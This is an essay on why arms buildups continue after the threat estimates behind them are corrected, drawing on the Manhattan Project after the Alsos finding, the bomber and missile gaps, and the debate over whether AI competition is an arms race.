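# Arms races and AI buildups after the threat estimates behind them are corrected

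## Threat estimates, corrections and what momentum means

Robert McNamara became US Secretary of Defense in January 1961 with orders to measure and close the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles able to reach another continent). He recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within three or four weeks he found that the United States was ahead. By September 1967, the United States had 1,000 launchers for Minuteman ICBMs and 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines, according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967).

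Governments and companies often justify a buildup of weapons or technology by a threat estimate, a judgement of what a rival has, intends or will soon be able to do. A correction happens when new evidence shows that the estimate was wrong and reaches the people who decide. The buildup may then stop, shrink or continue, and the people who continue it may have good reasons. For example, the launcher count of 1967 doesn't by itself show that anyone had ignored the finding of 1961, since the Soviet Union had some missiles and could build more.

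### How analysts arrive at a number

In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a historian of American intelligence on the Soviet Union, divides the Cold War work of estimating into three parts: what Soviet leaders meant to do, what forces they had, and how they planned to use them. The results went into National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgements of the US intelligence agencies, with dissents noted. Nearly all the collection and analysis concerned forces, while analysts mostly assumed what the strategy was.

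To forecast a rival's forces a few years ahead, an analyst needs to know what the rival has now, how fast its factories can make more, and how large a force it wants. Uncertainty about any of these makes the forecast more uncertain. For example, if an analyst knows only that a plant can make between 2 and 10 missiles a month, its capacity over three years could be anywhere from 72 to 360. Actual production could be lower if the rival chooses not to run the plant at full capacity.

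According to Garthoff, American analysts leaned towards the worst case they found plausible. They reasoned that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would lead only to "over insurance". Because they had little hard information, their overestimates could be very large. At the end of 1957, intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, when it actually had four. McNamara defended the same principle in his 1967 speech, saying that planners must assume a "worst plausible case" about both a rival's capabilities and its intentions.

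Hedging means building more than the best estimate requires because being wrong would do great harm. It can be sensible, but it is harder to defend when it happens twice. According to Garthoff, nobody ever asked directly whether American policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them within the estimate. A prudent planner might then take the top of the estimate's range, adding a second hedge to a figure that already included one.

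Threat estimates are sometimes too low. Garthoff also lists underestimates from the 1950s, including those of Soviet military spending, ground forces, medium bombers and uranium production. He thinks most of that decade's errors, high or low, had no important influence on policy. The cases that people study and regret are a selected subset of all estimating errors.

### Three ways of being wrong

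An estimate can be wrong about what the rival has. In August 1950 an internal Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) memorandum put the number of usable Soviet atomic bombs at 25, but Garthoff notes that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. Ten years later, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet armed forces had 4,325,000 men. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared 3,624,000, and some people in the CIA suspected that he was telling the truth. Garthoff lists Soviet manpower in the late 1950s among the overestimates. Better counting can, in principle, correct such errors.

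Estimates of intentions are harder to check, because photographs can't settle them. In November 1950 the agencies warned that Soviet leaders might deliberately provoke a general war. They expected the danger to last through 1954 and Soviet relative strength to peak around 1952. A month later they would not rule out that Moscow had already decided on war. They did not call a deliberate war unlikely until January 1952, and then only for that year. No such war came, but that doesn't prove the earlier fear wrong, because Western rearmament may have changed Soviet minds. Meanwhile, a parallel series of estimates kept placing Soviet readiness a year and a half to two years ahead, so the predicted date moved later as time passed.

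The remaining possibility is an error about what the technology can do. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who worries about this in AI in particular, because a state can fake an advance fairly easily and others may then spend heavily trying to copy something that nobody can build. The error can also arise without deception. Two rivals can both sincerely believe in a machine that will never work, and each will take the other's spending as a sign that it will. Spying won't help much, because an accurate report of the rival's programme won't change the shared belief, which only tests of the technology can correct.

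The effect of a correction depends on which error it removes. Officials who learn that a rival has few missiles may still believe, rightly or wrongly, that it intends to build many.

### When the rival is reacting

Garthoff thought that American estimators, with rare exceptions, treated the Soviet threat as something fixed to be measured and overlooked that Soviet programmes might partly be responses to American ones.

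Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the British navy before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that strong could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and favoured building, without considering a fourth in which neither side builds.

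According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara described an "action-reaction phenomenon" when he explained why the United States had been slow to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which is meant to shoot down incoming missiles. He said a heavy American defence would give the Soviets a strong motive to enlarge their offensive forces until they had cancelled it out. This complicates the correction of threat estimates, because a forecast that is too high when analysts make it can come true later as a result of the buildup it set off.

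Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that arming is sometimes the best policy open to a state, given its surroundings. In those cases, he accepts even the risk of provoking a war as part of the best available option. He uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a buildup that is poorly matched to the state's security environment and leaves the state less safe than restraint would have.

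A mistaken estimate therefore doesn't always lead to a suboptimal buildup. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, fear of a German bomb turned out to be mistaken, but American scientists were "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942 given how little they could know. A state can also assess its rival correctly and still respond with the wrong weapons.

### Whether AI competition is an arms race

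All of this comes from the study of weapons, and scholars disagree about whether it applies to AI. American officials often talk as if it does. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, collect examples, including the White House's AI Action Plan, which describes a "race to achieve global dominance", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's remark that in military AI "speed wins". Some researchers also think in terms of a race. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) are about the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), above all by the United States and China. AGI is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. The papers differ on whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI.

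Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues against calling AI competition an arms race. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with military uses among many others. He then applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, driven by their competition. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in a race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. The United States and China arguably qualify as comparable rivals, but Scharre finds nothing like a race in their spending on AI. Bloomberg Government estimated that American military research and development in AI came to $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

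A share as small as 0.7 percent limits how much this spending can add to budget growth, which is what Wallace's test concerns. If the Pentagon had doubled that $5 billion in a single year, the whole defence budget would have grown by about an extra 0.7 percentage points. The figure is old, but Scharre still put the share at roughly 1 percent in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, where he described the contest as one over which military can adopt the technology well.

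Most of the money spent on AI is private. James Lewis, writing for the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, sees dozens of firms competing for revenue and market share, which bears little resemblance to two states stockpiling weapons. He adds that threats are harder to estimate in AI. Navies could count battleships, but AI has so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that people can support almost any claim about who is ahead by choosing the right ones.

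*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports that scholars tend to agree with the sceptics about AI as a whole. Many prefer the term "technology race", and allow that such a race could contain an arms race in military applications. That seems about right, and it suggests why a correction may have less effect in AI than in a missile programme. A company that builds data centres to serve the customers it expects will still expect those customers after learning that a foreign competitor is weaker than it feared.

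The security dilemma, however, does carry over. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create one, since each country reads the other's accelerated investment as hostile intent. They also deny that the race has a finish line, because AI knowledge leaks quickly through publications, copying and the movement of researchers, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. They concede that some technological leads have lasted decades, in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. AI systems able to improve themselves might also give a lasting lead, they acknowledge, but only if the gains compound exponentially, which they doubt. Here the dispute over the word "race" becomes a disagreement about what the technology can do. A small chance of losing justifies an enormous hedge if being first brings permanent dominance, but a much smaller one if it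 brings only a few months' advantage.

### Momentum, and when finishing is still rational

Time's *The Missing Card* quotes McNamara on a "mad momentum" in the development of all new nuclear weaponry. As an explanation, this comes close to saying that buildups continue because they continue. A narrower definition is more useful. Momentum is the continuation of a buildup after the threat estimate has been corrected, when neither the remaining threat nor the low cost of finishing explains it. Identifying momentum therefore requires first working out how much of the continued buildup those two reasons explain.

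In an invented example, a programme costs 100 and is worth 150 if the threat is real and nothing if it isn't. Officials put the probability that the threat is real at 0.8, so the programme's expected worth is 0.8 × 150 = 120. They start the programme because this exceeds its cost.

Then a correction cuts the probability to 0.25, and the expected worth falls to 0.25 × 150 = 37.5. The programme would no longer be worth starting at its full cost of 100. But if 70 has already been spent, finishing costs only another 30, which is less than 37.5, so the officials should finish. If only 40 had been spent when the correction came, finishing would have cost 60, and they should have stopped.

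The rational choice switches from stopping to continuing once 62.5 has been spent, when the remaining cost equals the expected worth. An outside observer who sees only that the programme continued after the correction can't tell a rational decision at 70 from momentum at 40. The date of the correction can matter as much as its content, so an official who wants the programme to survive and suspects that bad news is coming has a reason to spend quickly.

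The case for hedging depends on how much the programme is worth if the threat is real. Suppose that being caught unprepared would be a catastrophe, and the programme would then be worth 600. At a probability of 0.25, its expected worth is 150, which justifies starting it from scratch even after the correction. Defenders of a buildup can therefore lose the argument about probability and still justify the spending. Unlike an error about the rival, an error about the technology inflates the estimate of what the programme is worth if the threat is real, so a better count of the rival's forces won't correct it.

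The example assumes that the officials can't recover money already spent, that half a programme is worth nothing, and that they know the remaining cost. The last assumption is the weakest. If the final 30 turns out to be 50, the decision to finish at 70 was a mistake. The arithmetic also leaves out the rival's response, which may turn a programme with a positive expected value into the kind Glaser calls suboptimal.

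When neither threat nor cost explains why a buildup continues, other factors might. Jervis mentions pressure from a military-industrial complex that values arms for their own sake, and observes that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their actual vulnerability. Sometimes a programme undergoes a change of rationale, in which it keeps its funding but the reason given for it is replaced.

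### Five questions for each case

Telling these explanations apart takes the same five pieces of information every time.

1. What did people estimate? The range and the date count as well as the headline figure, and so does the subject: the rival's forces, its intentions or the technology.
2. What was true? Archives can often answer this for the Cold War. In the current AI cases people still dispute whether the estimate was wrong, and if it wasn't, there is no correction to study.
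3. Who learned of the error, and when? An analyst may know years before a minister does, and a minister years before the public.
4. What did spending then do? The fair comparison is with the plan as it stood before the correction, because a budget can rise on commitments that officials made earlier.
5. What reason did they give for going on? A new reason may be perfectly honest. It still has to be worth the money that the programme has yet to spend.

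## The atomic bomb project after Germany was found to have no bomb

The Manhattan Project, run by the US Army with British help, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It began largely because scientists and officials feared that Germany would build one first. In late November 1944, the physicist the Army had sent to Europe to investigate concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to building one. The project continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

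### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction years earlier. He drafted a letter of warning that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. According to the Nuclear Museum, many scientists believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead.

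The letter had little effect at first. Roosevelt set up a small committee, and the government spent about $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941, according to historian Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. Senior American science administrators doubted that a bomb justified taking scientists from other war work.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less enriched uranium (uranium with a higher share of the isotope that splits most readily) than people had believed. A British committee concluded that the United States or Germany could build one, and in the summer of 1941 a British emissary pressed the case in America. Wellerstein notes that the calculation was too optimistic and that German scientists had made a better one. The error therefore raised the estimate of the German threat, because it made a bomb seem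 easier for Germany to build as well.

Fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work. He correctly assumed that German physicists understood the possibilities as well as he did, but he was wrong to assume that their government would act on them. The warning also suited Compton, who wanted to speed up the American programme. By the end of the year Roosevelt had approved a crash effort expected to cost $400 million.

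### What Germany had decided

Germany had by then decided not to make such an effort. Wellerstein dates the decision to a review by German Army Ordnance in early 1942. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay that uses the bomb project as a warning to people working on AI, dates it to June 1942 and attributes it to Hitler. The dates may refer to different stages of the same decision.

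Belfield and Wellerstein both give time and resources as reasons Germany didn't try to build a bomb. Belfield writes that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that other weapons needed the materials and workers. Wellerstein adds that German officials expected to win soon anyway. Belfield also says that Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, couldn't rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Wellerstein doesn't list this among the reasons, and the other reasons would have been enough without it. Germany kept a small programme to develop a nuclear reactor.

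The Germans made the opposite error. They thought a bomb impractical and judged it extremely unlikely that anyone else would build one during the war. When captured German physicists heard the news of Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that some "dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities, according to transcripts quoted in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013). Each side had assumed that the other would reason as it did, so only the Americans, who thought a bomb feasible, believed they were in a race.

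### How the correction reached officials

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had correctly concluded that the German bomb programme was making no real progress. It told the Americans, who accepted this a year later. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, Paul Rosbaud, and saw no sign of industrial work on the scale a bomb required. They could also follow Heisenberg's movements easily, which would have been unlikely if he were running a secret crash programme.

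General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote to a senior British officer in January 1944 that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely. He still wouldn't accept this as final, because Germany reportedly had enough uranium and its scientists had taken an early interest, and he wanted both facts explained first. Germany was also accumulating heavy water, and according to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for it was a uranium chain reaction. But a reactor also uses a chain reaction, so the heavy water was consistent with the modest programme that Germany actually had.

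Groves was hedging, and his standard of proof was very hard to meet while Germany was still fighting, because an agent who had seen no bomb factory couldn't rule out that one existed. The civilians above Groves seem to have changed their minds sooner. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in a serious race.

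Groves also sent a mission of soldiers and scientists, called Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and look for German atomic work. It began in Italy, where the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick guessed that Germany would need at least a decade to make a bomb, as Nevington War Museum's *ALSOS Missions* recounts. They had done no atomic work for the Germans, so this was only informed opinion. Evidence from Paris and from the Philips factory in Eindhoven then pointed to the University of Strasbourg, according to The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023).

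When the Alsos team reached Strasbourg in November 1944, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Heisenberg's, had gone to Germany but left his papers and calculations behind. HistoryNet reports that the captured scientists wouldn't talk, so Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, took a pile of documents back to his tent and read them, including letters exchanged with Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and wasn't likely to have one in a reasonable time. This evidence was stronger than any before it because the Germans had written the papers for their own use. Goudsmit still wanted confirmation, and Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies had seized the remaining German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

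Nobody announced the finding to the people building the bomb. Groves presumably told James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, but others had to work it out. Belfield stresses this secrecy, but a reader commenting on his essay objects that the other scientists there had the same information as the one man who left. By the end of 1944 they seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target, so secrecy is a weak explanation for why they stayed.

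### The state of the project in November 1944

The project's workforce had already peaked when Goudsmit opened the Strasbourg papers. It reached about 125,000 in June 1944, after most of the construction was done, and fell steeply only after the war ended. Spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Atomic Archive puts the cost at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Nearly three-quarters of the $1.89 billion went to plant, which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, and the rest to operations. Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent. Most of the money went to building factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, Washington, which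 made plutonium, the other bomb fuel.

The factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford had produced very little by late 1944. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, reconstructs their output from declassified records. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kg of enriched uranium. By 19 November 1944, Oak Ridge had shipped 5.4 kg, or 8 percent of that amount, and was adding about 77 grams a day. At that rate, it would not have shipped the rest until the end of 1946. As of December 1944, Hanford had not yet separated any plutonium.

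The plutonium bomb also had an unsolved design problem. In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos had found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the gun design they had planned, which fires one piece of material into another. They turned to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, but nobody knew whether it would work.

Output then rose quickly. Oak Ridge had shipped enough uranium for one bomb by 17 July 1945, the day after the first successful test of the plutonium design. In June 1942 Bush and his deputy James Conant had expected weapons by 1944, but by that December they expected six bombs in the first half of 1945.

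These delays weakened the case for building a bomb to deter Germany as much as the Strasbourg papers did, because by late 1944 planners expected the war in Europe to end before any bomb was ready. The scale of the American effort was also evidence that Germany had no comparable project, since a country under heavy bombing was unlikely to be running one that large undetected.

### Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

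Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, drew that last inference. He had joined the project so that the Allies could threaten retaliation if Hitler got a bomb. In a passage reproduced in *Leaving Manhatten Project* (2005), he says he never envisaged that the Allies would use their own bomb, even against Germany.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies, though he admits he may not have the exact words. He also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, his fear of the Germans building a bomb first was groundless. He asked to leave when it became clear towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project. In a later spoken account, quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had stayed until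 then because the Germans might still have found a shortcut.

Rotblat's accounts of why he left differ in emphasis. According to The New York Review of Books, he said in e-mails near the end of his life that hearing of the Alsos finding from Chadwick made him decide to leave. His 1985 essay gives more weight to the slow American progress and the approaching end of the war in Europe. He recorded both accounts decades later, but they agree on when he left and that Germany was the reason.

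Security officers made it difficult for Rotblat to leave by producing a thick file that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the dated conversations in it were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving with colleagues. He agreed to tell them that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The Nuclear Museum says the United States didn't let him back in until 1964 because he had been accused of spying.

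Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because Germany had no bomb. When he asked others why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. Of the reasons he heard, only the argument about Japan was a reason to finish the bomb. Curiosity and career worries would have kept people at work whatever the Alsos mission had found about the German program.

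Scientists in Chicago, who had less work left to do, raised objections in 1945. The Franck report, written by a committee under the physicist James Franck, argued against using the bomb on a city without warning. A panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and the Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, considered demonstrating the bomb harmlessly to Japan instead, but rejected the idea.

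In July Szilárd circulated a petition that 70 scientists signed. As Belfield summarises it, the signatories wanted the bomb used only if Japan had refused to surrender and President Truman personally decided to use it. They recalled that its original purpose was defence against Germany, and warned that rival powers with such weapons would put every city in danger of sudden annihilation. The petition didn't reach Truman. Belfield blames Secretary of State James Byrnes, while Wellerstein writes more generally that the military chain of command obstructed Szilárd.

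The Franck report and the petition were about how to use the bomb. By the summer of 1945 even the dissenters were no longer debating whether to finish it.

### From Germany to Japan and the world after the war

The project's purpose changed without any single decision. Wellerstein writes that it "shifted almost imperceptibly" from countering a German bomb to using an American one first, against Japan. As early as June 1943, Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would change if they had Japan in mind as the target instead of Germany. If Rotblat remembered the dinner correctly, Groves was thinking about the Soviet Union by March 1944.

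These dates come before Strasbourg. Officials already had other uses for the bomb in view when they lost the German threat as a reason for it in November 1944, so it would be too simple to say that they only then went looking for a new one.

Serious planning began in late 1944 and continued through the spring. A Target Committee of officers and scientists recommended large cities, and its members hoped the bombing would awe and terrify the rest of the world as well as Japan. Stimson's Interim Committee dealt with the bomb's use and what should follow it, including domestic laws and proposals for international control. Wellerstein writes that Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer all foresaw secret nuclear arms races and thought a particularly horrific first use would persuade other countries to accept control. The Franck committee and the signers of Szilárd's petition also feared an arms race but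 drew the opposite conclusion.

The German threat remained a public justification for the project after it had stopped guiding the work. Wellerstein notes that officials sometimes stressed the project's continuity with the research of 1939 because fear of the Nazis was easier to justify than what came later.

### Whether momentum explains it

Belfield argues that the scientists were rushing to win a race that didn't exist, and that the main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, though any such figure is a guess. The project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, which he thinks would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He suggests that international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953.

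Readers of the essay replied that this was hindsight, since in 1942 the Nazis might still have gained a monopoly on the bomb. Belfield largely accepts this point about the decision to start the project, but finds it more striking that accurate information in 1944 didn't stop the buildup.

The usual defence of continuing the project is that the country was at war, most of the money had been spent and the weapon was nearly ready. The weapon was not nearly ready in November 1944, when Oak Ridge had shipped a twelfth of the uranium needed for a bomb and implosion was unproven. The claim about money can be checked roughly using Wellerstein's figure for the Army's average spending in 1944, which is $2.5 million a day. If that rate had continued until Hiroshima, the amounts still to be spent at three dates would have been as follows.

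| Date | What officials had learned | Still to spend before Hiroshima | Share of $1.89 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence saw no serious German programme | $1.46 billion | 77% |
| End of November 1944 | Goudsmit found no German bomb | $620 million | 33% |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany had surrendered | $225 million | 12% |

Spending probably fell after its 1944 peak, so the two later figures are more likely too high than too low. The project had spent about two-thirds of its money by the time of the Strasbourg finding, but less than a quarter when the British reached the same conclusion.

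Suppose the bomb's only purpose was to deter Germany, and Goudsmit's finding left a 1 percent chance of a German bomb. To justify spending another $620 million to finish the American bomb, deterrence would then have had to be worth at least $62 billion if Germany did have a bomb. That is about a fifth of what the whole war cost the United States. Someone as cautious as Groves might have accepted that figure to deter a weapon that could destroy London, provided the American bomb was ready in time. After Germany surrendered, the chance was zero, and deterrence could not justify spending even $225 million.

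The war with Japan still gave the United States a financial reason to finish the bomb. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project at $20 billion through August 1945, in 1996 dollars, and the whole American war at about $3.3 trillion. The United States fought for roughly 1,350 days, so the war cost about $2.4 billion a day. At that rate, the project cost about as much as eight days of war, and the third of its cost that remained in November 1944 equaled less than three days. If officials gave the bomb a 50 percent chance of working, it had to shorten the war by about six days to repay the remaining money, not counting any lives saved. Historians still argue about whether the bomb caused Japan's surrender, but in 1944 and 1945 it was reasonable to think that it might shorten the war by a week.

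The remaining cost of the project after November 1944 was small compared with the cost of the war, which was still going on, so continuing it doesn't qualify as momentum, at least in terms of money. This comparison doesn't settle whether dropping the bombs was right, and it leaves out the people they killed and the arms race that the Chicago scientists feared. It also doesn't show that anyone made the comparison at the time. Officials could have reached a defensible result without ever reconsidering the project, and Wellerstein's account of an almost imperceptible shift suggests that they did.

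The spending in the year before Strasbourg is harder to justify as a response to Germany. When the British assessment arrived, more than three-quarters of the money was still unspent, and the Americans spent about $900 million in 1944 alone. Groves's hedge justifies some of this spending, and the possible use of the bomb against Japan justifies more, though at that point nobody could promise a working bomb before the war ended.

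Production after the war needs a separate justification, because the bomb was finished and the war was over. The workforce shrank, but by the end of 1946 Oak Ridge was shipping about 2.3 kg of enriched uranium a day, nearly seven times the rate of July 1945. By then it had shipped enough for 17 Hiroshima bombs. The plants were already built, running them was cheap by comparison, and the expected rival was now the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949, only four years after the war, which Belfield attributes to their extensive spying on the Manhattan Project.

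## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1967

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American analysts had to work out how soon it could deliver one to the United States. In the 1950s they forecast far more Soviet heavy bombers, and then far more ICBMs, than the Soviet Union went on to deploy.

### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new heavy bombers, which NATO called Bisons, at an air display near Moscow. Western observers counted more than they had expected. According to later accounts, the same planes had circled back and flown past again. American analysts soon forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of heavy bombers, but it had only 30 Bisons in 1956 and built 93 in all, according to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*.

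American U-2 reconnaissance planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and their photographs of bomber bases showed no sign of a large Bison fleet. The intelligence agencies took longer to lower their forecasts. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared two of them in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In November 1957 the agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. A year later they expected 100 to 200. The delay is understandable, because photographs of airfields could correct the count of existing bombers, but the forecasts also depended on how many more the factories would build.

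In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower requested, largely for B-52s. Boeing kept building them until 1962, four years after the bomber-gap forecast collapsed. In September 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* put the Soviet force at about 150 heavy bombers and tankers. The United States had 555 B-52s by then.

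Missiles, which were cheaper, seem to have done more to end B-52 production than the corrected estimate of Soviet bombers did. The Air Force wanted another 52 B-52s in 1961, but McNamara refused, mainly because missiles could hit most targets faster and were more likely to survive an attack. He estimated that a wing of B-52s, with its tankers and missiles, cost as much as 250 Minuteman missiles. He also thought the existing bomber force was large enough, but he didn't list the small number of Soviet bombers among his reasons.

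### Forecasting Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), dates the missile controversy to an estimate that December, which described the Soviet programme as having extremely high priority and perhaps being a crash effort. In this period all the agencies projected up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, and the Air Force disagreed with the others only when they began to lower their numbers.

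The number of Soviet missile tests gave the first reason to lower estimates of Soviet missile strength. By November 1958 the Soviet Union had carried out 10 tests, and a panel of missile experts advising the CIA expected the total to reach 30 to 40 by the following summer, but it reached 25. The panel correctly concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, but it still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

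Khrushchev encouraged such forecasts. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and in June a CIA paper treated the claim as fact.

The table gives the main forecasts, mostly as Parkinson and Potter report them. The figures for mid-1961 in the August 1960 rows come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which the CIA prepared that May. From 1960 the agencies counted launchers, because a missile without a launcher is not an immediate threat.

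| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | up to 500 | – | – |
| February 1960 | Joint range | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| | Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| | State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
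| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Majority | 10–25 (that month) | – | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Later count | | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The Army and Navy came closest throughout, although their figure of 50 in August 1960 was still about twelve times too high. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, officials sidelined these dissents. The dissents did appear in the estimates, but Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, chose the CIA's figure of 400 for mid-1963 as the best approximation.

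Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes of August 1960 supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its budget requests. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so a small Soviet force suited them. Their estimates may have been closer to the truth partly for that reason, which makes it hard to say whether a reader in 1960 should have trusted them more than the Air Force's. The State Department also leaned towards high figures, although it had no missiles to buy.

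The Air Force's position rested on an argument as well as self-interest. Its intelligence chief, General James Walsh, accepted that the Soviet programme wasn't a crash effort but disagreed with the other agencies about its purpose. They thought the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed imminent, while Walsh thought it wanted decisive superiority. Someone who held his view would expect production to keep rising whatever the rate of testing.

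Politicians had noticed the lower forecasts by January 1960. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Dulles to explain why "the yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that the new figures also reflected better evidence, but the senators remained sceptical. John Kennedy, among others, supported the Air Force generals, and he campaigned for president that year on the claim that the country was falling behind.

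Eisenhower's officials doubted the missile gap in 1960, but they had no photographs that could settle the matter. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, a 1968 CIA paper, acknowledges that the intelligence agencies didn't discover their error until 1961. The National Park Service's history of the Minuteman therefore overstates what the government knew when it says that spies and U-2 photographs had proved Soviet weakness and that the administration couldn't say so without exposing its sources.

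### What the satellites changed

In early 1960 the agencies re-examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have been deploying ICBMs. They confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. They rated none as probable, four as possible, twelve as undetermined, and the rest as doubtful or negative.

The Air Force said the missing missiles were in the parts of the Soviet Union that U-2 planes hadn't photographed. CIA analysts found this harder to believe after asking American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. Roland Inlow, chief of the CIA's Guided Missiles Branch, calculated that deploying 500 Soviet missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, an effort that should have left traces. But the successful Soviet tests continued, and analysts couldn't see why a country would keep testing a missile it didn't mean to deploy.

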